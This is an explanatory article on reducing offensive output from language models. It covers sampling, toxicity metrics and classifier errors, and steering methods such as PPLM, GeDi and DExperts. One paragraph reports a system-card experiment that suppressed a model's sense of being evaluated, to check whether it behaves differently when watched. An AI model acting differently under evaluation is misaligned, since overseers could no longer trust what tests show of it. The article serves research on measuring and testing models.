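# Detoxifying language models by controlled decoding and prefixes: how it works, what offensive output remains, and who answers for it

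## How a language model comes to write offensive text

Detoxification makes a language model less likely to write offensive text. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of human writing to predict the next word of a passage, and it writes by predicting one word after another. Some of the writing it learns from is insulting or hateful, and so is some of what it produces. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested five models and a range of remedies. They found that every remedy reduced the offensive output, but concluded that "no current method is failsafe".

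Many of the remedies are forms of steering, which changes what a trained model tends to write without retraining the whole model. Controlled decoding alters the model's word probabilities as it writes. A prefix is a sequence of words, or of trained numbers that stand in for words, placed before the user's text. Both make offensive output rarer but don't eliminate it, so a developer who uses them has to work out how much remains and may have to answer for it.

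### From scores to words

A model works with tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

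Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a number the operator sets. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Setting $T$ below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the software draws an offensive word, the model then continues from text that includes it.

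Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with logits of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0, and the fourth was a slur. At $T = 1$, softmax gives them probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 14% and 3%. Lowering the slur's logit by 2 cuts its probability to roughly 0.4%. But $e$ raised to any finite power is greater than zero, so no finite reduction removes the token altogether.

The usual way to exclude improbable tokens is nucleus sampling, which was designed to prevent dull and garbled text, not offensive text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared ways of generating text from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they sampled from the full probability distribution, it wrote gibberish. They attributed the gibberish to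 an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough that the sampler often picks one.

Nucleus sampling removes the tail by keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$ and setting all the others to zero. It then divides each remaining probability by the set's total, so that they again add up to 1. With $p = 0.9$ in the example above, the first two tokens reach only 83%, so the third is kept and the slur is removed. The probabilities of the three remaining tokens rise slightly, to 63%, 23% and 14%. The size of the set changes from word to word, typically between one token and a thousand. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens, which is too few where many words would fit and too many where only one or two would. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023)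 later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token left has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language.

Cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens removes an offensive word that falls there, but if the context makes the word likely, it stays and its probability rises slightly. Several steering methods also make such a cut and adjust the probabilities of only the remaining tokens, so that the text stays readable.

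### What counts as toxic

Most researchers in this area adopted their working definition of toxicity along with Perspective API, an automatic scoring tool developed by Jigsaw. Under this definition, toxic language is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of a discussion. The tool gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and can score far more text than people could read.

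This definition depends on how a text affects its reader, and readers differ. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that the judgement depends on who is rating, their cultural background and the context they infer. Sarcasm and political complaint are typically hard to judge. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, add that the judgement also depends on who is speaking and when. Their example is the word "queer", which was long widely considered a slur but which LGBT+ people have since reclaimed. Other reclaimed words remain acceptable only from members of the group concerned, a condition that is hard to apply to a program's output.

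A second limit comes from scoring outputs one at a time. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish "pointwise" stereotyping, which is visible in a single text, from "distributional" stereotyping, which appears only across many. One fantasy story with a male villain demeans nobody, but if a model writes a thousand such stories and the villain is never a woman, that is a pattern. Repeatedly pairing women's names with passive verbs is another. Even a good scorer of single texts will miss both patterns, so a model could in principle stop producing toxic text entirely and still show them.

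### Toxicity in the training text

Training rewards a language model for matching the statistics of its training text, so its offensive output may come from that text. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from about eight million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, and it blocked a list of offensive forums. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents, or about 340,000, still scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity. At least 40,000 documents in the set had also appeared on a forum that Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 on one that it banned. Welbl and colleagues put the toxic share at 0.6% in C4, a web corpus whose makers removed every page containing a word from a list of bad words.

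The difference carries over to the models. With no prompt, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic text in 33% of batches of 25, while the model that Welbl and colleagues trained on C4 did so in 16%. This comparison is loose because the models also differ in size and design. But training data clearly matters, because removing more of C4 while keeping the model fixed also lowered the figure. Dropping every document with a score above 0.2 lowered it to 9%. A stricter threshold gave 11%, so the decline was not perfectly smooth. Dropping everything above 0.05 left only 22% of the documents, and the model trained on them still produced toxic text in 4% of batches.

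Xu, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Leashing the Inner Demons* that a language model can produce text more toxic than its training data. A sample of 5,000 texts from GPT-2's training set had an average toxicity score of 0.133. When a large version of GPT-2 continued 5,000 ordinary creative-writing prompts, such as a request for a happy story about a dog, the average was higher under every common sampling method. They attribute this to GPT-2 spreading its probability more evenly over the vocabulary than its training text does, so that rare words, including offensive ones, turn up too often. As evidence, they report that toxicity under nucleus sampling began to rise only when $p$ reached 0.9, which places many of the toxic tokens in the last tenth of the distribution.

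That is probably part of the explanation, but it can hardly be all of it, because the average was still about 0.22 when the sampler could choose only among the ten most likely tokens, well away from the tail. The comparison is also between fiction and web pages, and fiction contains more quarrels. When Xu and colleagues used toxic prompts instead, the pattern reversed and offensive words moved to the top of the distribution, so trimming the tail would not remove them.

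*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to hesitate before filtering training data as hard as possible. Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. With 10% 4chan text, average toxicity on one standard test rose from 31 to 46 on a scale of 100. But when they steered both versions by shifting the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs, the version trained on 4chan did better. Weak steering reduced its toxicity to 20, whereas the clean version needed medium steering to reach that level and lost more of its general ability to predict text. This is probably because a model that has seen more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so steering against it affects the model's other abilities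 less. The models were small, with only two training runs per mixture, and Li and colleagues say that practitioners would have to find the right proportion by experiment. Still, the result makes it hard to judge a data policy without knowing what the developer will do to the model afterwards.

### Where a developer can intervene

Between the raw training text and the reader there are six places to act.

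| Place | What the developer does | An experiment that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes, adds or labels toxic documents before training | Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 by toxicity score |
| Weights | Trains the existing model further | Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on non-toxic documents |
| Prefix | Puts words or trained vectors before the user's text | Li and colleagues added an instruction to keep outputs respectful |
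| Internal activations | Shifts the model's internal numbers as it runs | Li and colleagues shifted 30 of the model's attention heads |
| Next-token probabilities | Raises or lowers logits before each draw | Gehman and colleagues raised the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text |
| Finished output | Scores the complete text and draws again if it fails | Welbl and colleagues drew up to four texts and stopped at the first that passed |

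Changing the data requires a new training run, which took about five days on 128 specialised processors for the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Welbl and colleagues. Few users can afford that, and many cannot change the model's weights either. Steering is appealing because someone who only runs the model can do it, by changing the prefix, the activations or the next-token probabilities. Checking the finished output requires no access to the model's internals, but it leaves the model's tendencies unchanged. A developer can combine several of these methods, and combinations produced the lowest toxicity scores in Welbl and colleagues' tests.

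### With and without safety training

The base model is the model before anyone steers it. Most of the early experiments used base models with no safety training, mainly GPT-2 and later OPT, a family of models from Meta. These models learned only to continue text, so if a prompt contains the first half of an offensive sentence, the model will supply a second half.

Current chat models go through much more training and filtering. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes filtering the training data, then training the model further to make it an assistant with particular values, then adding classifiers that block some high-risk requests. Anthropic's own website also uses a system prompt with safety instructions, which is a prefix in the sense used here. Without this prompt, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than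 its recent predecessors, and adding the instructions improved the results. OpenAI trains its models in what its *GPT-5* system card calls "safe-completions", and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports safer responses to challenging requests than the previous model gave, with fewer needless refusals.

Training a model to chat does not by itself make it safe. When Li and colleagues put their clean model through general instruction training, its toxicity score fell only from 31 to 28. Safety training does not eliminate offensive output either. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that an updated GPT-5 scored 0.853 out of 1 on non-violent hate and 0.706 on harassment. OpenAI had built those tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, so the scores do not measure how often an ordinary user sees such text, but they show that the failures had not gone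 away.

This limits what the steering experiments can show about commercial chatbots. A method that halves GPT-2's toxicity starts from a high rate, in a model that does not refuse requests. Newer studies test models that are only somewhat closer to commercial chatbots. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) includes an "uncensored" chat version of Meta's Llama 2 among its test models, presumably because a model that refuses leaves little to detoxify. The results apply most directly to people who run open models themselves, and who now have better tools. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) presents a free IBM toolkit for building and comparing steering methods, and Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, describes Steerling-8B,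 a model designed to let its operator add or suppress a concept as it generates text.

In 2026, large companies use steering partly to test their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, reports experiments that suppressed the model's internal representation of being evaluated, to see whether it behaved differently. The first version of the document also announced a hidden safeguard against requests for help in building rival AI systems. According to the text quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the safeguard would make answers less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", in about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic revised the document two days after publication, and such requests now go to a different model. Neither the experiments nor the safeguard addressed toxicity.

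## Measuring how often a model writes offensive text

To find out whether steering works, a developer has to measure how often the model writes offensive text with and without it. Most researchers use the test that Gehman and colleagues introduced in 2020, or a variant of it.

### The standard test

The test has four steps:

1. Collect a large number of prompts, each the opening of a sentence, and sort them into toxic and non-toxic.
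2. Have the model continue each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time.
3. Score every continuation, without its prompt, using Perspective API.
4. Summarise the scores for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

The summary consists of two numbers, and both depend only on the worst of the 25 continuations. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts for which that highest score is at least 0.5. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, then

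$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j}\, s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model continues two prompts, and the highest scores are 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Its expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and its toxicity probability is 50%. Neither number shows whether the first prompt led to one offensive continuation or to 25.

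The usual prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues took from an open copy of GPT-2's training text. Offensive sentences are fairly rare on the web, so a random sample would have contained few. The researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut every sentence in half. The first halves, about 12 tokens long on average, became the prompts. The roughly 22,000 prompts that scored 0.5 or higher count as toxic, and the other 77,000 as non-toxic.

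The label "non-toxic" is a little misleading. About 50,000 of the original sentences scored 0.5 or higher, but only 22,000 of the openings did, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must come from sentences that scored as toxic when read whole. Many of these prompts stop just before the offensive part, and a base model is then fairly likely to supply it.

Without steering, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, did no better, with toxicity probabilities of 0.87 and 0.50. Even when set to write like Wikipedia, another model, CTRL, had toxicity probabilities of 0.82 and 0.44.

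A toxicity probability of 0.48 for GPT-2 means that about half of the prompts led to at least one offensive continuation in 25 attempts, not that about half of all continuations were offensive. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew a single continuation per prompt from GPT-2, and about 4.2% of those that followed non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Converting between this per-output rate and the per-prompt rate takes some care because offensive outputs cluster on certain prompts.

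Both standard metrics also rise with the number of texts sampled, so results are comparable only if they use the same number. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. Gehman and colleagues usually drew 25 continuations per prompt, but only 10 for PPLM, a steering method that adjusts the model's internal state as it writes, because it needed 14 seconds per text. PPLM's toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts was the lowest in their comparison, but it would probably have been higher with 25 continuations.

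### What a score of 0.7 means

A toxicity score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how offensive the text is. As Welbl and colleagues point out, a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 does not mean that the text is more severely toxic. A mild swear word can therefore score higher than a carefully worded insult. Similarly, if steering lowers expected maximum toxicity from 0.75 to 0.5, the worst outputs may have become milder, or the offence in them may have become harder to detect.

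Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both treat the score as a calibrated probability, so that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 would be toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) rejects this reading. According to documentation the paper cites, Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the tool, normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic, but few models write toxic text that often.

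A text with a high score is much less likely to be toxic if it comes from a model that rarely offends. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in a set split evenly between toxic and harmless texts, the odds are 7 to 3. In a model whose outputs are toxic 5% of the time, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so the odds drop to 7 to 57, a chance of about 11%. This calculation only illustrates the effect, because it assumes that the model's texts otherwise resemble the comments Jigsaw used, which is doubtful.

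### Where people and the classifier disagree

Perspective API was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, which differ from the text a language model writes. To check how much this matters, three of the researchers behind RealToxicityPrompts judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective API on 88% of the documents but only 80% of GPT-2's texts. With so few texts, the second figure could be off by about eight points in either direction.

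Perspective API marked text as toxic more often than crowdworkers did in a study by Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021). Their paper, *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested a method that lowers the probability of words that the model would be more likely to produce if asked to be offensive. They took 100 of the prompts that had led every unsteered model to produce highly toxic text, had a large GPT-2 continue them, and showed each continuation to three crowdworkers. Perspective API marked 69% of the unsteered outputs as toxic, while the crowdworkers marked 39%. Averaged over six attributes, including threats and profanity, the rates were 43.8% for Perspective API and 25.2% for the crowdworkers. Schick and colleagues say the classifier found each attribute about twice as often as people did, though the ratio ranged from about 1.3 for attacks on someone's identity to 2.3 for threats.

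The classifier's scores and the crowdworkers' judgements were much closer on how much self-debiasing helped. It cut the toxic share from 69% to 31% by the classifier's scores, a reduction of 55%, and from 39% to about 20% by the crowdworkers' judgements, a reduction of 49%. These results suggest that automatic scores overstate how toxic a model is but measure relative improvement fairly well.

High automatic toxicity scores become less reliable as detoxification gets stronger. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 outputs from every model they tested, with extra outputs from the top of the scale so that there would be enough to compare. Across methods, the average human rating fell along with the average score. But among outputs scoring above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. For the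 most strongly detoxified models, most high-scoring outputs were false alarms.

Many of these false alarms came from words for groups of people. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Such words are common in abusive comments, so a classifier trained on those comments learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Jigsaw's researchers reported early on that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce such errors.

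The test's design causes some errors too. Stopping after exactly 20 tokens can cut a harmless last word down to a rude one, which the classifier then flags as offensive. It can also leave too little text for anyone to judge. When Welbl and colleagues used longer outputs and removed unfinished sentences, people and the classifier tended to agree more.

Human ratings aren't an exact standard either. Agreement among the raters in that study was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any "true" rate of offensive output therefore depends on who the raters are and what instructions they are given.

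### How errors change the reported rate

Let $r$ be the share of outputs that people would call toxic, $h$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is then

$$\text{reported rate} = r\,h + (1-r)\,f$$

Misses reduce the first term, and false alarms add the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones:

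| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged outputs that are really toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 14% |

At a true rate of 10%, the classifier's misses outnumber its false alarms, so the reported rate is too low. At 0.1%, false alarms account for nearly all of the reported rate, which is almost six times too high. If a developer reduced the true rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall by only a little more than half. Toxicity probability makes the problem worse because one false alarm among 25 continuations is enough for a prompt to be counted as producing toxic text. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of about 12% with this classifier, if the classifier's errors were independent.

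A developer can also lower the measured rate of offensive text without making anyone safer, by training the model to avoid harmless texts that cause false alarms. In practice, the model may stop writing about gay people.

The classifier probably doesn't miss the same share of toxic outputs before and after steering, which makes comparisons less reliable. If the steering method learned to recognise toxicity from Perspective API or a similarly trained classifier, the offensive outputs that get past it will tend to be ones that Perspective API also misses. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers throughout the field use the same tool to label the training data and then to score the result. They also report that the tool systematically misses implicit hate. Welbl and colleagues sensibly used one classifier to discard outputs and another to measure the result, although both were trained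 on online comments.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move elsewhere, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many people will need a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the tool, including 61 that evaluated language models with it and 29 that filtered training data with it. In 2023 Lucy Vasserman, an engineering manager at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it on their models (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*).

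Jigsaw retrained the tool from time to time, often without telling users, so the same text could get different scores at different times. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, and the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public comparison run at Stanford. The toxicity rates of 13 models changed, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

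Steering methods were affected as well. UDDIA, a 2022 method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the figure was 0.236. Someone comparing a new method's fresh scores with the published figure would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's update. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all outputs at the same time and to assume that any unreleased outputs have outdated scores. The same warning applies to GPT-2's 2020 figure of 0.48.

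After December, nobody will be able to rescore texts with the tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still check how closely a new classifier's scores match the tool's. For new work, the group recommends human labels where possible, along with open classifiers whose exact version others can obtain.

None of the available replacements is a full substitute:

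- **Detoxify** is an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it, which is the problem that researchers had with Perspective API.
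- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are open models that take a written policy and judge text by it. This makes the definition explicit, but two teams that write different policies will measure different things.
- **PolyGuard** is an open classifier for 17 languages. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that it beat earlier safety classifiers by 5.5%, but it labels responses as harmful, a category that covers more than rudeness.

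Some researchers now use a general language model to do the scoring. *TriEval* (2026) describes one such testing pipeline and gives Perspective API's unannounced changes as a reason for it. Switching to a language model helps only if the researchers publish their instructions to it and keep to one version, since a company can also change a model on its servers without notice.

### Other languages and other tasks

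RealToxicityPrompts is in English, and researchers have since built counterparts in other languages. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), RTP-LX covers 28 languages, with prompts adapted to each language by people and labels provided by native speakers. PolygloToxicityPrompts has 425,000 prompts taken from real text in 17 languages. Its developers found that toxicity tended to be higher in larger models and in languages with less training text available.

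That second result may partly reflect the classifier, because PolygloToxicityPrompts relies on Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that the tool rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With errors that large, a comparison between languages needs human labels like those in RTP-LX.

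Even in English, the measured rate depends a lot on the task. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, gave five older chat models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. When the models continued the toxic prompts, between 0.5% and 5.9% of single outputs scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity, depending on the model. When they were told to summarise the same prompts instead, the rate rose to between 18% and 24% for four of them, while Llama 2's fell from 5.9% to 3.6%.

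Gugg and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary tests miss a serious weakness. That reading seems too strong, since they told the models to summarise without omitting or rephrasing anything, and a faithful summary of an insult will often repeat it. Still, a company that sells a summarising tool would want to know the second figure, which it would not have got from the standard test.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to suit fields such as finance and chemical engineering while keeping the hostile intent. The share of responses rated toxic dropped, reaching zero in finance for three of the five models. They think technical vocabulary makes the classifier miss toxic text. The models may also have answered more politely in a professional setting, or the rewriting may have softened the prompts, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

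In one study, researchers ran every model output through four classifiers from four different safety tests and found that most pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance. Some disagreement is expected, because one classifier looks for compliance with dangerous requests and another for hateful statements. On RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective API and a classifier for implicit hate agreed most closely, but their agreement was only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A developer who replaces Perspective API with another safety classifier should therefore expect different measured rates of offensive text, and perhaps a different ranking of methods.

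### Rates for recent models

Newer chat models still write offensive text when the prompt is offensive. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave open models about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and asked for continuations of about 150 words. They compared ordinary chat models with "reasoning" models, which get extra training to work through a problem before answering. The table shows the share of single outputs that scored 0.5 or higher under a neutral system prompt.

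| Chat model | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.0% | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 21.3% | s1.1-14B | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.3% | s1.1-7B | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.3% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.7% |

Models trained to reason were usually more toxic, though the last row shows a large exception. Rates among the chat models differ by a factor of nine, so no single rate is typical of them. The figures may also be too low, because Perspective API reads only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and 150 English words take up roughly 900.

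Kini and colleagues call their per-output rate "toxicity probability", although the original metric counts prompts. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, use the same name for an average score. On toxic prompts, they report 99.5% for Mistral 7B but a maximum score of 0.86. An average can't exceed the maximum, so their description must be wrong somewhere. It is still clear enough that the chat versions were less toxic than the base versions on non-toxic prompts, where the figure was 5% rather than 22% for Mistral 7B and 3% rather than 20% for Llama 3.1.

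Results from ToxiGen, a set of statements that demean minorities mostly without slurs, vary even more. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic output rates between 34% and 40% for four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Gugg and colleagues also drew prompts from ToxiGen, but none of the five older models they tested exceeded 1.5%. Differences in how the two teams prompted the models and scored the outputs probably explain most of the gap, since chat models are unlikely to have become that much worse in a generation.

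The standard toxicity figures are missing for the largest commercial models. Kini and colleagues found that the technical reports for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 include tests of safety and stereotyping but none of toxicity. OpenAI's scores on its deliberately difficult hate and harassment tests are not a substitute for the standard figures.

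## Steering each word with a second model or classifier

Most controlled decoding changes the logits just before sampling the next token. Methods differ mainly in how they select which tokens to make less likely, and the simplest base this on the token alone.

### Banned words and fixed boosts

A word filter sets the probability of every word on a list to zero. Gehman and colleagues tried one on GPT-2 with a public list of profanity and slurs. The toxicity probability fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 on non-toxic prompts, and from 0.88 to 0.81 on toxic ones. A filter can't stop an insult made of ordinary words. Removing a swear word also raises the probability of the remaining tokens, including any offensive ones missing from the list.

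Vocabulary shifting adjusts every token a little instead of banning a few. From documents labelled toxic or non-toxic, Gehman and colleagues learned how strongly each token goes with non-toxic text. In simplified form, if $w_i$ is that association for token $i$ and $u_i$ is the token's logit, the new logit is

$$u_i' = u_i + \beta w_i$$

With the strength $\beta$ set to 3, the toxicity probability was 0.39 on non-toxic prompts and 0.80 on toxic ones, slightly better than with the filter. But about four-fifths of the non-toxic prompts that had led to offensive text still led to it.

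Both methods treat a word the same way wherever it appears. "Trash" is harmless in a sentence about recycling and insulting after "you are", but a fixed adjustment penalises it in both places or in neither. Distinguishing the two uses requires a second model or a classifier that takes the preceding text into account.

### PPLM: changing the hidden states

As a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate numbers, called hidden states, for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that changes these hidden states. PPLM needs a classifier that estimates from the hidden states how likely the text is to have a wanted attribute, here non-toxicity. The classifier can have about 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model.

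For each new token, PPLM goes through four steps:

1. The language model runs as usual, and the classifier estimates the probability that the text is non-toxic.
2. The software works backwards through the model to find the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each stored number on the classifier's estimate.
3. It shifts the stored numbers slightly in the direction that raises the estimate, usually repeating this between three and ten times.
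4. The model runs again with the shifted numbers, and the software draws a token from the new probabilities.

If $H$ stands for the stored numbers, $\Delta H$ for the total shift so far and $a$ for the wanted attribute, each repetition of the third step is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

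The shift starts at zero. The step size $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's length affects each update.

Without safeguards, this procedure soon produces nonsense that satisfies the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises shifts that move the model's predictions far from the original ones, and draws each token from a blend of the shifted and original probabilities. To compute the blend, it raises the shifted probability to a power between 0.8 and 0.95, raises the original to one minus that power, and multiplies the two. A token to which the original model gives a very low probability therefore stays fairly unlikely.

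Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on texts that began with the name of a group of people. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". The rise could be chance, and ruling that out with the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 1,600 texts with steering and as many without. Even so, the average for the three groups fell from 10% to about 7%, which doesn't show that one group had not benefited. The reduction was much larger on prompts that an algorithm had constructed to provoke racist text, from 63.6% to 4.6%.

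Dathathri and colleagues argued that changing hidden states works better than reweighting the output probabilities. When they steered GPT-2 towards a topic such as science or politics, people judged 48% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, compared with 36% for a method that reweighted the output. They reasoned that raising the probability of a list of science words doesn't make related words outside the list more likely. This is a good argument against word lists, but it doesn't apply to GeDi and DExperts, which can judge every possible next word in context. Both also avoid the backward passes through the large model that make PPLM so slow.

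### GeDi: rating every candidate at once

An ordinary classifier scores one text at a time. So with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, checking how each possible next token would affect toxicity would take 20,000 runs for every token written. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to two runs by using a language model as the classifier.

GeDi uses a class-conditional language model, which learns from labelled examples to predict the next word of a text given the text's label. It runs once with the label "non-toxic" and once with the label "toxic". Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule then converts these predictions into the probability that the text would be non-toxic if a given token came next. Write $c$ for the non-toxic label, $\bar{c}$ for the toxic label and $x_{1:t}$ for the text so far with the candidate token added. If both labels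 are equally likely to begin with,

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})}$$

Suppose the earlier words give no clue about whether the text is toxic, and the candidate word is three times as likely in a toxic text as in a non-toxic one. The probability that the text is non-toxic is then $1/(1+3)$, or 25%. Krause and colleagues also adjusted for the length of the text, which made the method more reliable when lengths varied.

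GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this class probability, raised to a power $\omega$ greater than 1:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x_t) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t)\; P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. At $\omega = 2$, a token with a class probability of 25% has its weight multiplied by 1/16. GeDi then discards the tokens with the lowest class probabilities, but keeps enough to hold a set share of the total probability, along with any token whose class probability is above a threshold.

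Comparing two labels also cancels out whatever the two kinds of text have in common. Krause and colleagues trained one class-conditional model on positive and negative film reviews. Used on its own, it tended to turn every prompt into a film review. When they used it to guide GPT-2, it did not make a word like "cinematic" more likely, because the word was likely under both labels. GPT-2 took on the right tone while keeping to other subjects. The guide can also be much smaller than the model it steers. Krause and colleagues used a 345-million-parameter guide to steer a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

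### DExperts: an expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate guides. They trained one copy of GPT-2 further on non-toxic online comments to make an "expert", and another on toxic comments to make an "anti-expert". At each step, all three models read the same text. DExperts adds the expert's logits to the base model's and subtracts the anti-expert's:

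$$P_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

Here $z$, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Because softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, and subtracting them amounts to dividing. The formula is therefore equivalent to

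$$P_{\text{new}}(x_t) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{anti-expert}}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

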